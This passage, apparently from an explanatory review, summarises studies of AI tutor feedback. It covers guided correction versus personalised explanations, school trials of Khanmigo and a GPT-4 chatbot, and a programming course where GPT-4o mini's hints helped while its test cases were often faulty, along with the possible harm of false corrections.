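Guided correction raised scores on the practised skills by 9 points (0.24 standard deviations) over the average of the two explanation groups. Asher and colleagues had predicted no benefit, which makes the result more credible, but it was barely statistically significant (p = 0.048). The gain didn't carry over to the combined problem. Guided correction also took nearly twice as long, and the experiment didn't test whether the other groups would have caught up by spending the extra time on more problems.

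Personalised explanations had no detectable benefit over the generic one. The personalised group scored 6 points lower on the practised skills, a difference that could easily be chance. Given the uncertainty in that estimate, a benefit of more than about 5 points is unlikely. Participants who received any explanation rated the feedback as more helpful than those who saw only the correct answer, but they didn't reliably learn more. The Munich students' approval of their feedback is therefore weak evidence that they learned anything from it.

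This result is surprising if you expect precise diagnosis to be the main advantage of an AI tutor. The extra sentences may have added little because participants already had the right equation and a good general explanation. A wrong diagnosis may also do less harm in guided correction, because the tutor can revise it after the student's next answer, whereas an explanation based on a wrong diagnosis stays as it is. Asher and colleagues didn't test this. They also didn't report how often either kind of feedback misdescribed an error, and nobody reviewed the tutor's messages before participants saw them.

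The tutor helped participants correct 131 of their 206 errors. Those who corrected more of their errors also did better on the test, but this may be because they understood the problems better to begin with.

Asher and colleagues also summarise two larger trials in schools. In a two-year trial at 18 American middle schools, pupils who used Khanmigo, Khan Academy's AI tutor, gained 0.06 to 0.08 standard deviations a year on standardised tests. A review of 36 studies of human tutoring found an average gain of 0.32. Pupils turned to Khanmigo in only 17% of the sessions in which they had made errors. In the other trial, high school students who practised mathematics with an unrestricted GPT-4 chatbot learned less than those who used a textbook and notes. Students whose chatbot gave hints learned about as much as the textbook group. The usual explanation for the loss is that students asked the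 unrestricted chatbot for answers and did not work the problems out themselves, which is a different harm from false correction.

### Hints and faulty tests in a programming course

The programming study comes closer to measuring what bad feedback does. *A Classroom Study of LLM-Generated Feedback Intervention in Introductory Programming* (Heickal and Lan, 2026) followed 215 students through 17 weekly labs in a Python course in autumn 2025. When a program failed the instructor's tests, the student received a short hint from GPT-4o mini, a test case from the same model that was meant to make the program fail, or no AI feedback. Because the instructor's tests decided whether a program was correct, the model could not reject a working one.

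The odds that a student would eventually solve the problem were 2.3 times as high with hints as with no AI feedback, and students with hints solved it in slightly fewer attempts. Test cases made no reliable difference. Neither kind of feedback significantly changed the chance that a student's next attempt would be better, which was about one in three in every group.

The quality of the test cases was part of the problem. Heickal and Lan ran each one on both the student's program and a correct reference solution.

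| Test case | Student's program | Reference solution | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Valid | Fails | Passes | 66% |
| False positive | Fails | Fails | 24% |
| No effect | No difference between the two programs | No difference between the two programs | 10% |

A false positive is a test with the wrong expected output. For the function that counts the positive numbers in a list, it might give 3 as the expected output for [3, −1, 4], when the answer is 2. The student's program does have a bug, but a student who trusted this test would try to make the program count negative numbers as well.

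Students who received false positives had substantially lower pass rates than those who received valid test cases. This is consistent with false corrections doing harm, but it isn't proof, because GPT-4o mini may have written more faulty tests for harder problems or for programs further from working, and students would have done worse on those anyway. Similarly, Heickal and Lan describe all their results as associations because students received feedback only after failing. The course could easily catch every false positive by running each test case on the reference solution before showing it to the student.

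The hints were much more reliable than the test cases. GPT-4.1 judged 442 of them and found 409 helpful, 24 vague and 9 incorrect. A language model may miss some of another model's mistakes, but the gap is large enough that the hints were probably wrong less often. Some of their advantage may therefore come from their accuracy rather than their form.

### The harm of a false correction

None of these trials measured how students are affected when a model marks their correct work as wrong. In Asher and colleagues' experiment and in the programming course, only people who had made an error received the model's explanation of it. Herklotz and colleagues found errors in feedback on right answers but didn't test the students again to see what they had come to believe.

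Ippisch and colleagues cite a 2023 study of automatic grading, *Am I Wrong, or Is the Autograder Wrong?*, which found that grading mistakes can have significant negative effects on students. The effect was worst when the grader accepted a wrong answer, because students find that mistake harder to detect. A student whose right answer is rejected has a reason to look at it again.

This suggests that a missed error may do more harm than a false alarm. But a language model that rejects a right answer usually gives a fluent reason, which a student may find harder to dismiss than an incorrect mark alone. To measure the difference, researchers could show some learners a false correction of a right answer, mark others' right answers wrong without explanation, and test both groups on the same skill before telling them the truth.
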